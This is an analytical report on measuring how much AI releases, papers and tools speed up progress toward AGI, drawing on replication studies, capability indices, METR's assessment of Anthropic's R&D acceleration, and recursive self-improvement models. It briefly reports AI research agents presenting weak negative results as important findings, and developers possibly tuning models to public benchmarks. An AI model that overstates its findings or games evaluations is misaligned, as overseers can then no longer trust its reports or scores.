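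Cottier judged what had helped or hindered each team by comparing the money, chips, skills, data and ideas it needed with what it had. He ran no experiments, relying instead on public documents and on interviews or emails with about 30 experts, about 17 of whom had experience with large language models. He gave his best guesses, usually with a 90% interval.

He concluded that compute was the main obstacle. He estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, and that experiments and failed attempts brought the total to $49 million. In a typical project of this kind, compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries. The next biggest obstacle was finding people who could train such large models. Data was cheap by comparison and most of the ideas were public, so neither was a serious obstacle. By the time Meta replicated GPT-3, the total compute cost had fallen to about $6 million,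 partly because newer chips were up to six times as efficient.

Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that helped other developers most, followed by sponsored compute and then open-source training tools. The cloud company CoreWeave let EleutherAI use its chips for free, and French research agencies provided €3 million for training BLOOM. Meta, EleutherAI and BigScience all built on Megatron-LM, a code library that NVIDIA had published. Cottier called this process a diffusion cascade, in which tools, datasets and smaller models spread first and make it easier for others to build the large model that its developer has kept secret.

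His estimates of what publication changed vary a great deal with the channel and the recipient.

| What developers had or lacked | Who it affected | Best guess | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of GPT-3 | DeepMind and Google | 6 months faster | 1 to 18 months |
| GPT-3's published training settings | EleutherAI | 1 month faster | 0 to 3 months |
| No public training code | EleutherAI | 2 months slower | 1 to 6 months |
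| No public training code | Meta | 2 weeks slower | 1 to 6 weeks |
| No large public dataset, or code to prepare one | EleutherAI | 4 weeks slower | 1 to 10 weeks |

The largest effect was on the developers with the most resources. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips, but Cottier thought they had not realized how useful models like GPT-3 would be or how predictable the benefits of making them larger were. He thought that if OpenAI had not published GPT-3 and its earlier work on scaling, another group would have taken about six months to discover one or the other.

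Cottier guessed that wide access to the weights of OPT-175B and BLOOM would speed up progress on particular applications by about half a month, but would not significantly affect the general abilities that come from training with more compute and data. He advised developers to worry most about publishing algorithmic insights, followed by training data, models, software tools and training code, in that order.

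Cottier acknowledged that some of this evidence is weak. Many of his numbers could be several times too high or too low, the cases all came from one narrow field, and he based many conclusions on argument and intuition. He warned in the study's database that most of its cells would stay empty. The six-month estimate for DeepMind and Google is especially uncertain. A DeepMind researcher told him that colleagues had started scaling up language models before GPT-3 appeared, though GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Cottier couldn't tell whether that push came from inside knowledge, the paper or the later publicity. His estimate for the training settings is also inconsistent, at one month in the study's summary and two weeks elsewhere.

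### Chinchilla, ChatGPT and DeepSeek-R1

The 2022 Chinchilla paper helped other developers almost entirely through knowledge. DeepMind did not release the model's weights, but it published a rule for dividing training compute between model size and the amount of training text. Developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Cottier estimated that following the rule cut the compute needed to match GPT-3 by a factor of about three. In the simplest timeline model, with effective compute growing 15-fold a year, a threefold gain equals 148 days of progress, but only if nobody else would have found the rule.

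There is only indirect evidence that the paper made anyone faster. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio of training text to active parameters in open-weight language models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. By August 2025, recent models were using 20 times as much text per parameter as the rule recommends. Developers have increased the ratio, as the paper advised, but far beyond the level it recommended, perhaps because a small model trained on a lot of text is cheaper to run. It is hard to say how much of this they would have done without the paper. The claim that the paper increased the number of developers able to build powerful models is plausible but so far unsupported.

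ChatGPT, by contrast, drew a great deal of attention but involved very little new method. OpenAI released it as a website in November 2022, without weights, and had already published much of the approach behind it. The estimates of its effect, from one week to 16, are informed guesses by two people. The closest thing to evidence comes from GPT-3, where Cottier ranked publicity above free compute and free software. Interest in GPT-3 surged when people began posting demonstrations on Twitter, not when the paper appeared. But Cottier was very unsure whether the excitement had changed decisions at the leading companies. Internal records, such as those showing when and why Google and others approved larger budgets, could settle the matter for ChatGPT.

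DeepSeek-R1 helped other developers through several channels. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the model's weights and a paper on how it had trained the model to reason at length before answering. OpenAI had released o1-preview, the first prominent model of this kind, in September 2024 without publishing its training method. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts R1 at 130 days behind the first closed model with an equal score. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model, whereas open-weight developers had taken more than a year to match GPT-4's abilities.

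These figures show how quickly DeepSeek caught up with OpenAI, not how much R1 then helped other developers. They are better evidence of how much it helps to know that a result is possible. OpenAI kept the method and weights of o1-preview secret, yet its lead over open-weight models by this measure lasted only about four months. This evidence is not conclusive, because DeepSeek may have been working on reasoning models before September.

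The evidence for R1's own influence is mostly about how people reacted to it. Its launch briefly cut the market value of large American technology companies by hundreds of billions of dollars, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. This shows that investors noticed R1, but a fall in share prices doesn't help anyone train a model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. Even if this is true, R1 could still have accelerated AGI, because researchers can learn from a model that isn't used for such work.

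The gap between open and closed models doesn't show how much R1 sped up other developers either. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* gives estimates from Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox. Closed models led by an average of 8.04 percentage points in January 2024 and by almost nothing in February 2025, after R1, but the lead has since grown to 3.3 points. Closed developers could also read DeepSeek's paper, and if R1 helped them as much as it helped open-weight developers, it would have sped up the whole field without changing the gap. A better test would find out which developers adopted R1's training method, when they adopted it, and what they had planned before January 2025. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of the paper from that of the weights.

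### How far behind open-weight models are

The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones shows how quickly an ability becomes available to everyone even when its first developer doesn't release the weights. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the lag had averaged four months since January. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag was six months if they required the open-weight model's estimated score to be strictly higher. Their earlier study found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

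Averages of this kind tend to be higher than the lag on the day of a release, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. For example, in the newest figures, from December 2026, Raschka reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

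The choice of test matters more. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open-weight models lag by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers of open-weight models may be training on public test questions, or choosing methods that raise public scores. The gap may also arise because testers often keep private questions secret by running these models through outside providers, where a faulty setup can lower the scores. Epoch AI accepts that its own figure may be too low, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests.

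Estimates for cyber capabilities fall in between. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that lag for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months for the earlier GLM-5.2, compared with six to ten months in its previous internal evaluations. In 2022 Cottier gave a 70% chance that, for the next five years, at least one developer willing to share its models would be able to match the best results within a year. All of these estimates are within that one-year limit.

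### What withholding buys

A company that keeps its weights secret delays public access to a similar model by two to ten months. This figure helps in assessing misuse, because it is the time available to fix vulnerable software or warn the public. It is less useful for assessing acceleration, because the developers most likely to build AGI have strong models of their own and, if GPT-3 is a guide, gain little from weights that are already old. Weights released on the first day might help them more.

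The time competitors would need to reach the same result gives a rough idea of how much keeping it secret could delay AGI. If they would need four months, and half of the field's progress in that time would depend on having the result, secrecy delays AGI by two months. If only 5% would depend on it, the delay is six days.

But the lag is measured between whole models, each of which combines many methods, and a competitor can reach the same score with different ones. The lag also depends on how much other developers have already learned from the leading companies. Open-weight developers read published papers, hire people from other companies, and can train on the answers of closed models. If the leading companies published nothing and blocked such copying, the lag might well be longer, so a short lag today doesn't show that secrecy is pointless. The leading companies may also be further ahead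 than the measured lag implies, because they don't always release their best models.

Developers also need enough hardware to run a model once they have its weights. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that the weights of Kimi K3, a predecessor of K3.1 Pro, take up about 1.5 terabytes, and that Mozilla lists 64 or more specialised chips for running it. The best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top model on a general index, and the best for a single chip scored 23 points below. A small research group may therefore be much further behind than a well-funded company, even though both can download the same files.

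### Citations, downloads and adoption

Citations measure how much attention a paper gets, so they are an unreliable proxy for the time it saves other developers. Researchers cite a paper because they use its method, but also because they disagree with it, compare their scores with it or need an example for the introduction. A paper that introduces a popular benchmark may be cited by everyone who reports a score on it, whether or not it helped any of them build a better model. A famous author's paper may also attract more citations than an equally good one by a lesser-known author.

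Citations also count the same whether they come from a student project or from the developer of the most capable model. The companies closest to AGI keep much of their research secret. If one of them used an obscure method in its largest training run and told nobody, the method could matter enormously and gain no citations. Even an accurate count of users would leave out whether another group was about to publish the same idea.

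Download counts are available within days of release, which makes them attractive for rating code and weights. They show interest, but a download can come from a serious research project, an automated test or someone who never opens the file. Small models tend to get more downloads because more people can run them, although a large model may be more useful to a developer at the frontier.

Whether open-weight or closed models are ahead can depend on how use is measured. OpenRouter is a marketplace that sends developers' requests to hundreds of models. According to Tom's Hardware, eight of the ten models that processed the most text there in August 2026 were open-weight. But closed providers took 96% of the revenue between May and September 2025. Growth in the use of open-weight models between the two periods may explain some of the contrast, but price also matters, because people will use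 a cheap model for bulk work that they wouldn't pay much for. Neither figure measures how much of the work was AI research.

Adoption in later models is a better proxy, because a developer who builds a method into an expensive training run has usually decided that it works. Cottier could trace adoption in some detail because the developers of all nine models had published their designs and training settings. He was 70% confident that the leading companies would become more secretive. Assessors can still inspect the design of an open-weight model, though not always how its developer trained it. They could find the share of open-weight models released in the following year that use a given component, and multiply it by the logarithm of the component's compute-equivalent gain. A component with a gain of 1.5 in a tenth of new models would then score about twice as high as one with a gain of 1.02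 in all of them. The score would come too late to inform the original release, but assessors could use it to check how good people's earlier judgements were.

### Predicting influence

A laboratory that wants to rate an output before releasing it must forecast the output's influence. In *Proof of Time*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can make such forecasts. They gave each model information from before a cutoff date, asked about later events, and scored the answers once the outcomes were known. The models had no internet access, so they couldn't look up the results.

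For the citation tasks, the models had access to papers from three leading conferences on language processing between 2021 and 2024, with abstracts, authors and citation counts. They then received sets of four papers from 2025. One task was to pick the paper that would have the most citations, another was to rank all four, and a third was to place papers in broad ranges such as 10 to 50 citations. All four papers in a set came from the same conference and year, so a model couldn't succeed just by picking papers from conferences with more readers. Each task had 200 questions, and the researchers collected the citation counts in November 2025.

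Models that could search the files with software tools scored about 10 percentage points higher on citations than models that answered directly, which Ye and colleagues call a moderate gain. When allowed the most steps, the 11 models scored between 31% and 56% overall, but those scores also include other, often easier tasks, such as identifying which professor wrote a paper. An automated review of the agents' work by another model flagged luck or guessing in 43% of the runs that ended in a correct answer.

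Predicting peer reviewers' decisions was harder. The models had to say whether a new paper would be accepted to the conference's secondary collection, accepted to the main conference, named outstanding or named best. In the setting that Ye and colleagues reported in detail, the most accurate model was right 34% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Newer models may do better than these, which were from 2025, but reviewers' decisions are partly random, which limits how well anyone can predict them.

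Even a perfect score on the citation tasks would leave most of the problem unsolved. The models predicted attention over less than a year, but a method's contribution to AGI may take several years to appear. They also compared small sets of mostly ordinary papers. A laboratory deciding what to withhold has to recognise the one paper in many thousands that will change how everyone builds models, and a forecaster that ranks ordinary papers well could still miss every such paper.

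The same design could test this more directly. Researchers could give a model or a panel of experts several hundred new papers and ask which methods the most capable systems will be using in five years, though nobody could mark the answers until the early 2030s. Papers published by mid-2017, such as "Attention Is All You Need", wouldn't work because today's language models and experts already know which methods succeeded.

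## Rating released models by the record they set and the research they speed up

Anyone with access to a new model can test it on the day it comes out, whereas nobody can tell within a week how many developers will adopt a new paper's method. If the model beats every earlier one, the size of its lead gives a quick rating. But the lead shows what one developer has achieved, not what the model will enable. To rate that, an assessor has to measure how much using the model speeds up AI research, which is harder but closer to the purpose of a rating.

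### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score for each model, using the method from the "Rosetta Stone" paper. As well as a capability, C, for each model and a difficulty, D, for each benchmark, the method uses a slope, α, which describes how sharply a benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. It assumes that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

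A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 0.2, a model 5 points more capable scores 73%, one 10 points more capable scores 88%, and one 15 points more capable scores 95%. The first 5 points add 23 percentage points to the score and the last 5 add only 7, so the best models get similar scores on a nearly solved benchmark even when their capabilities differ.

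A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. The resulting capabilities allow a comparison between two models that have taken different tests, provided that a chain of shared tests links them. Chess ratings similarly allow a comparison between two players who have never met.

Epoch AI had to choose the scale, because adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged. It set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. A model at 165 would therefore be 15 points better than GPT-5, but calling it "10% better" would be meaningless. Fifteen points is about a year's progress, because the best score has risen by roughly 14 points a year since September 2024.

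### Two records in three days

According to Epoch AI's figures from September 2026, the best score was 162 at the start of the month. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 raised it to 165 on 1 September, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raised it to 167 on 3 September. At 14 points a year, each point takes 26 days, so Astra's 2 points equal 52 days of progress.

If Astra had come out first, it would have raised the record by 5 points, or 130 days, and Fable 5.1 would have set no record. Moving the release dates by a few days would have more than doubled Astra's rating without any change to either model.

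The Shapley value removes this dependence by averaging over the possible orders.

| Order of release | Credit to Fable 5.1 | Credit to Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 first (what happened) | 3 points (78 days) | 2 points (52 days) |
| Astra first | 0 points | 5 points (130 days) |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1.5 points (39 days) | 3.5 points (91 days) |

A quicker way to get the same numbers is to split each point equally among the models that passed it. Both models passed the 3 points from 162 to 165, so each gets 1.5. Only Astra passed the next 2 points, so it gets both. This also works for larger groups. If a third developer had released a model at 163 in the same week, all three models would have shared the first point, and Astra's credit would have fallen from 3.5 points to 3.33. Anyone who uses the method must therefore decide which models to count, and counting models from a longer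 period will usually leave less credit for each.

The Shapley value works for dividing credit afterwards, because the shares add up to the 5 points that the frontier moved. It is the wrong figure for deciding whether to release a model, because it averages over every order in which the models could have been released. On 2 September, OpenAI knew that Fable 5.1 was already out, so releasing Astra could raise the public record by only 2 points.

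Two points is also a small difference for an index that rests on a statistical fit. Astra set no record on another combined index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The company placed Astra 5 points behind Fable 5.1 on launch day (quoted in Willison, 2026) and level with it six days later, on a revised version of the index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Astra's credit would be zero on both versions, compared with 52 days on the ECI.

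### What a record leaves out

Artificial Analysis also found that Astra matched Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost per task. A research group on a fixed budget could therefore run about two and a half times as many tasks with Astra, but a rating based only on records wouldn't count this benefit. It also wouldn't count an open-weight model well behind the frontier, even if hundreds of groups build on it.

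Rating models by the record they set may also reward spending. A company that reaches 167 by spending five times as much on an ordinary training run gets the same rating as one that gets there with a new method, but other developers can learn more from the new method.

A model's release date also depends partly on safety testing and marketing, so a company that holds back a strong model for three months may get less credit than if it had released the model immediately, or none.

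If progress otherwise stays on trend, the 52 days are roughly the delay before some other model would have reached 167, not how much sooner AGI will arrive. If 5% of the field's progress during that delay depends on having Astra, AGI would arrive only 2.6 days sooner. The record doesn't measure that share, but a model's effect on the speed of research is evidence of it.

### Thresholds for speeding up research

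The AI R&D speed-up is the factor by which using AI models makes AI research progress faster. Several companies' safety policies set thresholds for it, or for something similar. These thresholds concern a model's effect on later models.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set a threshold at a dramatic acceleration, which it defined as two years of progress in one year, based on the average pace from early 2018 to early 2024.

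OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two levels. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

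Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also has two thresholds. One applies when developers have used a model to make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. The other applies when a model can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same total cost.

These thresholds are the closest thing in company policy to a rating of outputs by their contribution to AGI. They are very coarse, since a model either crosses one or doesn't, and Google DeepMind gives no number for "substantially". The levels that refer to a measured pace can also only be applied late, because people have to use a model for a while before anyone can tell whether progress has sped up.

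### From a faster pace to days

Suppose that research would advance by one day's worth of progress each day with the previous model, and that the new model makes it s times as fast. After a time T, researchers with the new model have made sT of progress, and without it they would have made T. The new model has put them ahead by

sT − T = (s − 1)T.

A speed-up of 1.1 that lasts six months puts researchers 18 days ahead. The speed-up period, T, ends when a successor arrives that would have been just as useful without the first model.

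The formula makes the companies' thresholds easier to compare. Anthropic's doubling for a year gives a lead of 12 months. OpenAI's fivefold pace gives the same lead if it lasts for three months, since (5 − 1) × 3 = 12. The two leads are similar in size, though they are measured against different years.

A new model should get credit only for what it adds to the previous one, but companies tend to report speed-ups compared with working without AI. If researchers work 1.6 times as fast with the old model as without AI, and twice as fast with the new one, the new model's speed-up is 2/1.6 = 1.25. Over four months, this puts them one month ahead. Using 2 in the formula would give four months, because it would also credit the new model with the speed-up from its predecessors.

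The lead belongs to whoever uses the model, so a speed-up at a single company usually moves the whole field by less.

### Shares of work and rates of progress

Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this takes direct evidence from inside companies. Most of that evidence comes from the companies themselves. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, complains in *When AI Builds AI* that the evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases.

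In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed regular measurements. The R&D Automation Index bears most directly on research, because it tracks how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. At AL0, the AI plays no part. At AL3, it does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and at AL5, it works with no human involvement. To place its work on this scale, Anthropic examined Slack messages and other internal records.

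Claude led 26% of the work (AL4) in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. These figures are self-reported, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

Even if the figures are exactly right, they measure shares of work, not speed, so the same index could go with quite different speed-ups. Suppose that the shares are of working time and that each task has to wait for the one before. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would be 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. If Claude instead did the 26% ten times as fast, sped up another 64% by one and a half times, and didn't affect the last 10%, research would take 0.026 + 0.427 + 0.1 = 0.553 of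 the old time, which makes it 1.8 times as fast.

This calculation is a case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest step limits the gain from speeding up the others. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude now produces code so quickly at Anthropic that human review has become the bottleneck. The amount of code Anthropic's engineers merged each day rose about 8-fold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but nothing suggests that its models were improving eight times as fast.

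Staff impressions are no more reliable than lines of code. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees, in informal Slack polls, estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast in October. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because an individual's productivity isn't the same as the company's. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. It also objected that the report overlooked how work could accelerate greatly well before full automation.

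### Anthropic's pace, measured from outside

In September, Anthropic found that there had been no sustained twofold acceleration, but its estimates were already rising. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the document it published with Claude Opus 5.5 that month. In the equivalent document for Haiku 5.5, it estimated 1.7 times.

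The most thorough outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which produced the estimate that the pace had roughly doubled. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

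The central figure comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to the online notes *Epoch AI*, this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. METR found that the scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

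METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, as METR guesses, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8. If the pace has instead risen by METR's lower figure of 1.3, the factor would be 1.24, and at its upper figure of 3 it would be 2.6. These factors describe all of Anthropic's models together, so they can't be used to rate any one release.

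The estimate could be too high. Infobae reports that METR warns the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. It could also be too low if automating more research tasks is about to speed up progress further.

Readers can't examine much of this themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who wrote that saying exactly what drives the speed-up risks "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Anthropic therefore treated evidence about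 its pace as information that could advance the field, and it may have been right. It also has a commercial interest in keeping such information from competitors, as McCandlish acknowledged.

The difference between September's finding and November's is smaller than it looks, because METR's data included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released, and its range extends well below 2. But the company may have been slow to recognise what was happening. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July were low, yet finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, as saying that Anthropic seems to have crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration as well.

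### Whether the speed-up feeds itself

A model that speeds up research helps produce a better model, which speeds up research again. How much credit the original model deserves for later rounds depends on whether the gains grow or shrink from one round to the next. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues, offers a way to work this out. Cunningham is also at METR, so the paper isn't fully independent of METR's other work.

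The loop has three links. More research effort leads to more efficient algorithms, more efficient algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort. For each link, the paper uses an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. If the product of the three elasticities is greater than 1, progress accelerates without any growth in staff or compute.

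Cunningham and colleagues assume that effort and efficiency have both grown about 3-fold a year, which gives an elasticity of 1. They estimate that a 1% rise in efficiency adds 0.065 points to a model's ECI score. To keep the loop going, those 0.065 points would have to make research at least 1% more productive, or about 15% per point. They estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that the actual figure has been around 9% per point since coding agents appeared.

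Each round of the loop therefore has about 0.6 times the effect of the one before (0.065 × 9 = 0.585), so the effect fades. Suppose an output makes researchers permanently 1% more productive. If the elasticities stayed constant, the direct effect would eventually make algorithms 1% more efficient, and all the rounds together would make them about 2.4% more efficient in total, because 1 + 0.585 + 0.585² + … = 2.4. A rating that counted only the direct effect would miss more than half of the total.

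The result depends heavily on the inputs. If algorithms become 10 times as efficient each year, which is Anson Ho's best guess when post-training is included, rather than 3 times, the first elasticity rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point. At 9%, progress would already be self-sustaining. But research effort may be growing much faster than 3-fold a year, which would raise the threshold. The paper cites OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation rough and think the return has been increasing lately.

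The 9% figure can also connect a model's record to its effect on research. Astra scored 2 points more than Fable 5.1, so it would make research 1.09² = 1.19 times as productive. If every developer switched to Astra at once, progress sped up by as much as productivity, and an equally good model would otherwise have arrived 52 days later, the field would be 0.19 × 52 = 10 days ahead. That is much less than the 52 days Astra gets for its record, and the true figure may be even lower because companies such as Anthropic had nearly equal models of their own. This estimate depends on the 9% figure, which is ultimately based on what engineers said about their own work.

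### Agents that do the research themselves

If a model could do good research without people, an assessor could more easily see its effect on progress by giving it a research question and judging the answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research*, using two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. They gave an AI agent each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 of model use, chips for experiments and full access to the internet. The original researchers then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

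Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the findings, since they aren't online, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question. Most other tests use tasks that a program can mark, such as making a small model train faster, so they don't test whether the agent can choose what to study. Developers can instead submit AI-written papers for ordinary peer review, but they can submit dozens and mention only the ones that are accepted. Peer review is also fairly random. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

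The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without help. Their papers scored 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, and both reviewers rejected them. The agents had proposed ideas much like the original researchers', but tested them on small or artificial datasets and then presented weak negative results as important findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their papers weren't good enough, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and they finished with less than half of the $3,000 spent.

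Two papers are a small sample, and the expert reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But bias alone can't easily explain the low marks they gave for unclear writing and unsupported conclusions. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Stronger models have come out since, so the results don't show what the best agents can do now.

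These failures are consistent with METR's estimate of a doubled pace. Anthropic staff told METR that progress comes mainly from people working with AI, and ETV Bharat quotes METR's view that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. An agent that can't choose worthwhile experiments may still save a lot of time for a researcher who chooses them. A rating that required autonomous research would give such a model no credit.

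### Compute, delays and early use

Faster coding helps less if researchers then have to wait for chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other training. If researchers produce ideas and code twice as fast but the company can't run more experiments, a queue builds up. Choosing experiments better would shorten it, but the research on how far labour can replace compute is inconclusive. METR saw no convincing evidence of a serious bottleneck at Anthropic within the next twelve months, but its view changed several times during the assessment.

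AI may also improve only some parts of training. Suppose a training run has two stages that each use half the compute. Even if AI makes one stage so efficient that it needs almost no compute, the other stage still needs half the original compute, so efficiency can at most double. A model's speed-up would look large at first, then shrink as the easy improvements ran out. An assessor who multiplied the early speed-up by a whole year would overestimate the lead.

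Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. They admit that this would be expensive, so they also propose asking managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. To rate a particular release, a company could instead give half its teams the new model and the other half the previous one for two months, then have the results judged by people who don't know which model each team used. This would measure the new model's speed-up over its predecessor, which is the right quantity, but few companies would want to keep half their researchers on an older model.

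Such a trial could still end too early. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the delay between an improvement in AI capability and the resulting increase in research productivity, and notes that only part of the potential gain may be realised. A team may need weeks to reorganise its work around a new model, and the experiments that the model makes possible may take longer to affect the next training run.

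A model can also speed up research before its public release. Suppose a company uses a model for three months before releasing it and for three months afterwards, with a speed-up of 1.2 throughout. It gains 18 days in each period. The company would keep both gains if it withheld the model from the public, since it could go on using it internally. The release should get credit only for what it adds elsewhere, which may be a lot for university groups but close to nothing for a rival with an equally capable model. A rating meant to inform the decision to train the model should count all of these gains, and would have to be made months before the model's score appeared on an index.

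## Safety research that also raises general capabilities

Safety research is the hardest kind to rate because methods that make a model safer often make it more capable too, and a rating of contribution to AGI measures only the gain in capability. RLHF is the most disputed example. Safety researchers at OpenAI helped develop it so that models would do what people want, and OpenAI later used it in ChatGPT.

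Anyone deciding whether such work is worthwhile has to weigh a gain in safety against days of acceleration, and the two have no common unit. The two effects can also be hard to tell apart. For example, a model that follows instructions more reliably is both less likely to do something its user didn't want and more useful as an assistant.

### Two rules for the side effect

Hendrycks and Mazeika compare a model before and after someone tries to raise its score on a safety metric. They call any accompanying rise in the model's general capabilities a capabilities externality.

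Part of the safety gain may have come with ordinary progress anyway. Suppose that among ordinary image classifiers, each extra point of accuracy usually comes with half a point of anomaly detection. A new method adds 5 points of detection and, as an externality, 4 points of accuracy. The usual trend accounts for 2 of the 5 points, so the method leaves the classifier 3 points better at detection than an ordinary one with the same accuracy.

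Truthfulness is one safety goal that can include a capability. A more truthful model might be more accurate, better calibrated (right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident) or more honest about what it believes. Accuracy is a general capability, so Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to focus on calibration and honesty.

One proposal is that researchers improve the ratio of safety to general capabilities by picking the work that gains the most safety per unit of capability. It suggests that those who want to be more cautious avoid capabilities externalities altogether, which in practice means picking work that adds almost nothing to capabilities. The ratio is awkward to use because it is infinite for any project with a safety gain and no externality, so it can't rank a trivial project of this kind below an important one.

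In an exchange on LessWrong, Hendrycks argued that avoidance is the better rule in practice, even though the underlying goal is to improve the ratio. The effects of research are uncertain, and large incentives and competition push people to make models superhuman. People who are allowed to accept capability gains in exchange for safety will therefore tend to persuade themselves that the trade is worth it. Someone trying to lose weight may likewise do better to keep no biscuits in the house than to decide about each one. Hendrycks also thought that a field with many researchers needs a goal they can measure. He acknowledged that he might just be particularly risk-averse.

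Christiano did not accept the ratio even as the underlying goal. He preferred something like

value = S − X·T,

where S is the safety progress, T is the acceleration, and X is the amount of safety progress that would make up for one unit of acceleration. He compared two projects, measuring both kinds of progress by the labour needed to achieve them.

| Project | Safety | Capability | Ratio | Value if X = 2 | Value if X = 12 |
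|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 1 | 0 | infinite | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed | 10 | 1 | 10 | 8 | −2 |

Both of Hendrycks's rules favour the narrow project. If one unit of capability counts as one unit of acceleration, Christiano's formula favours the mixed project unless X is more than 9.

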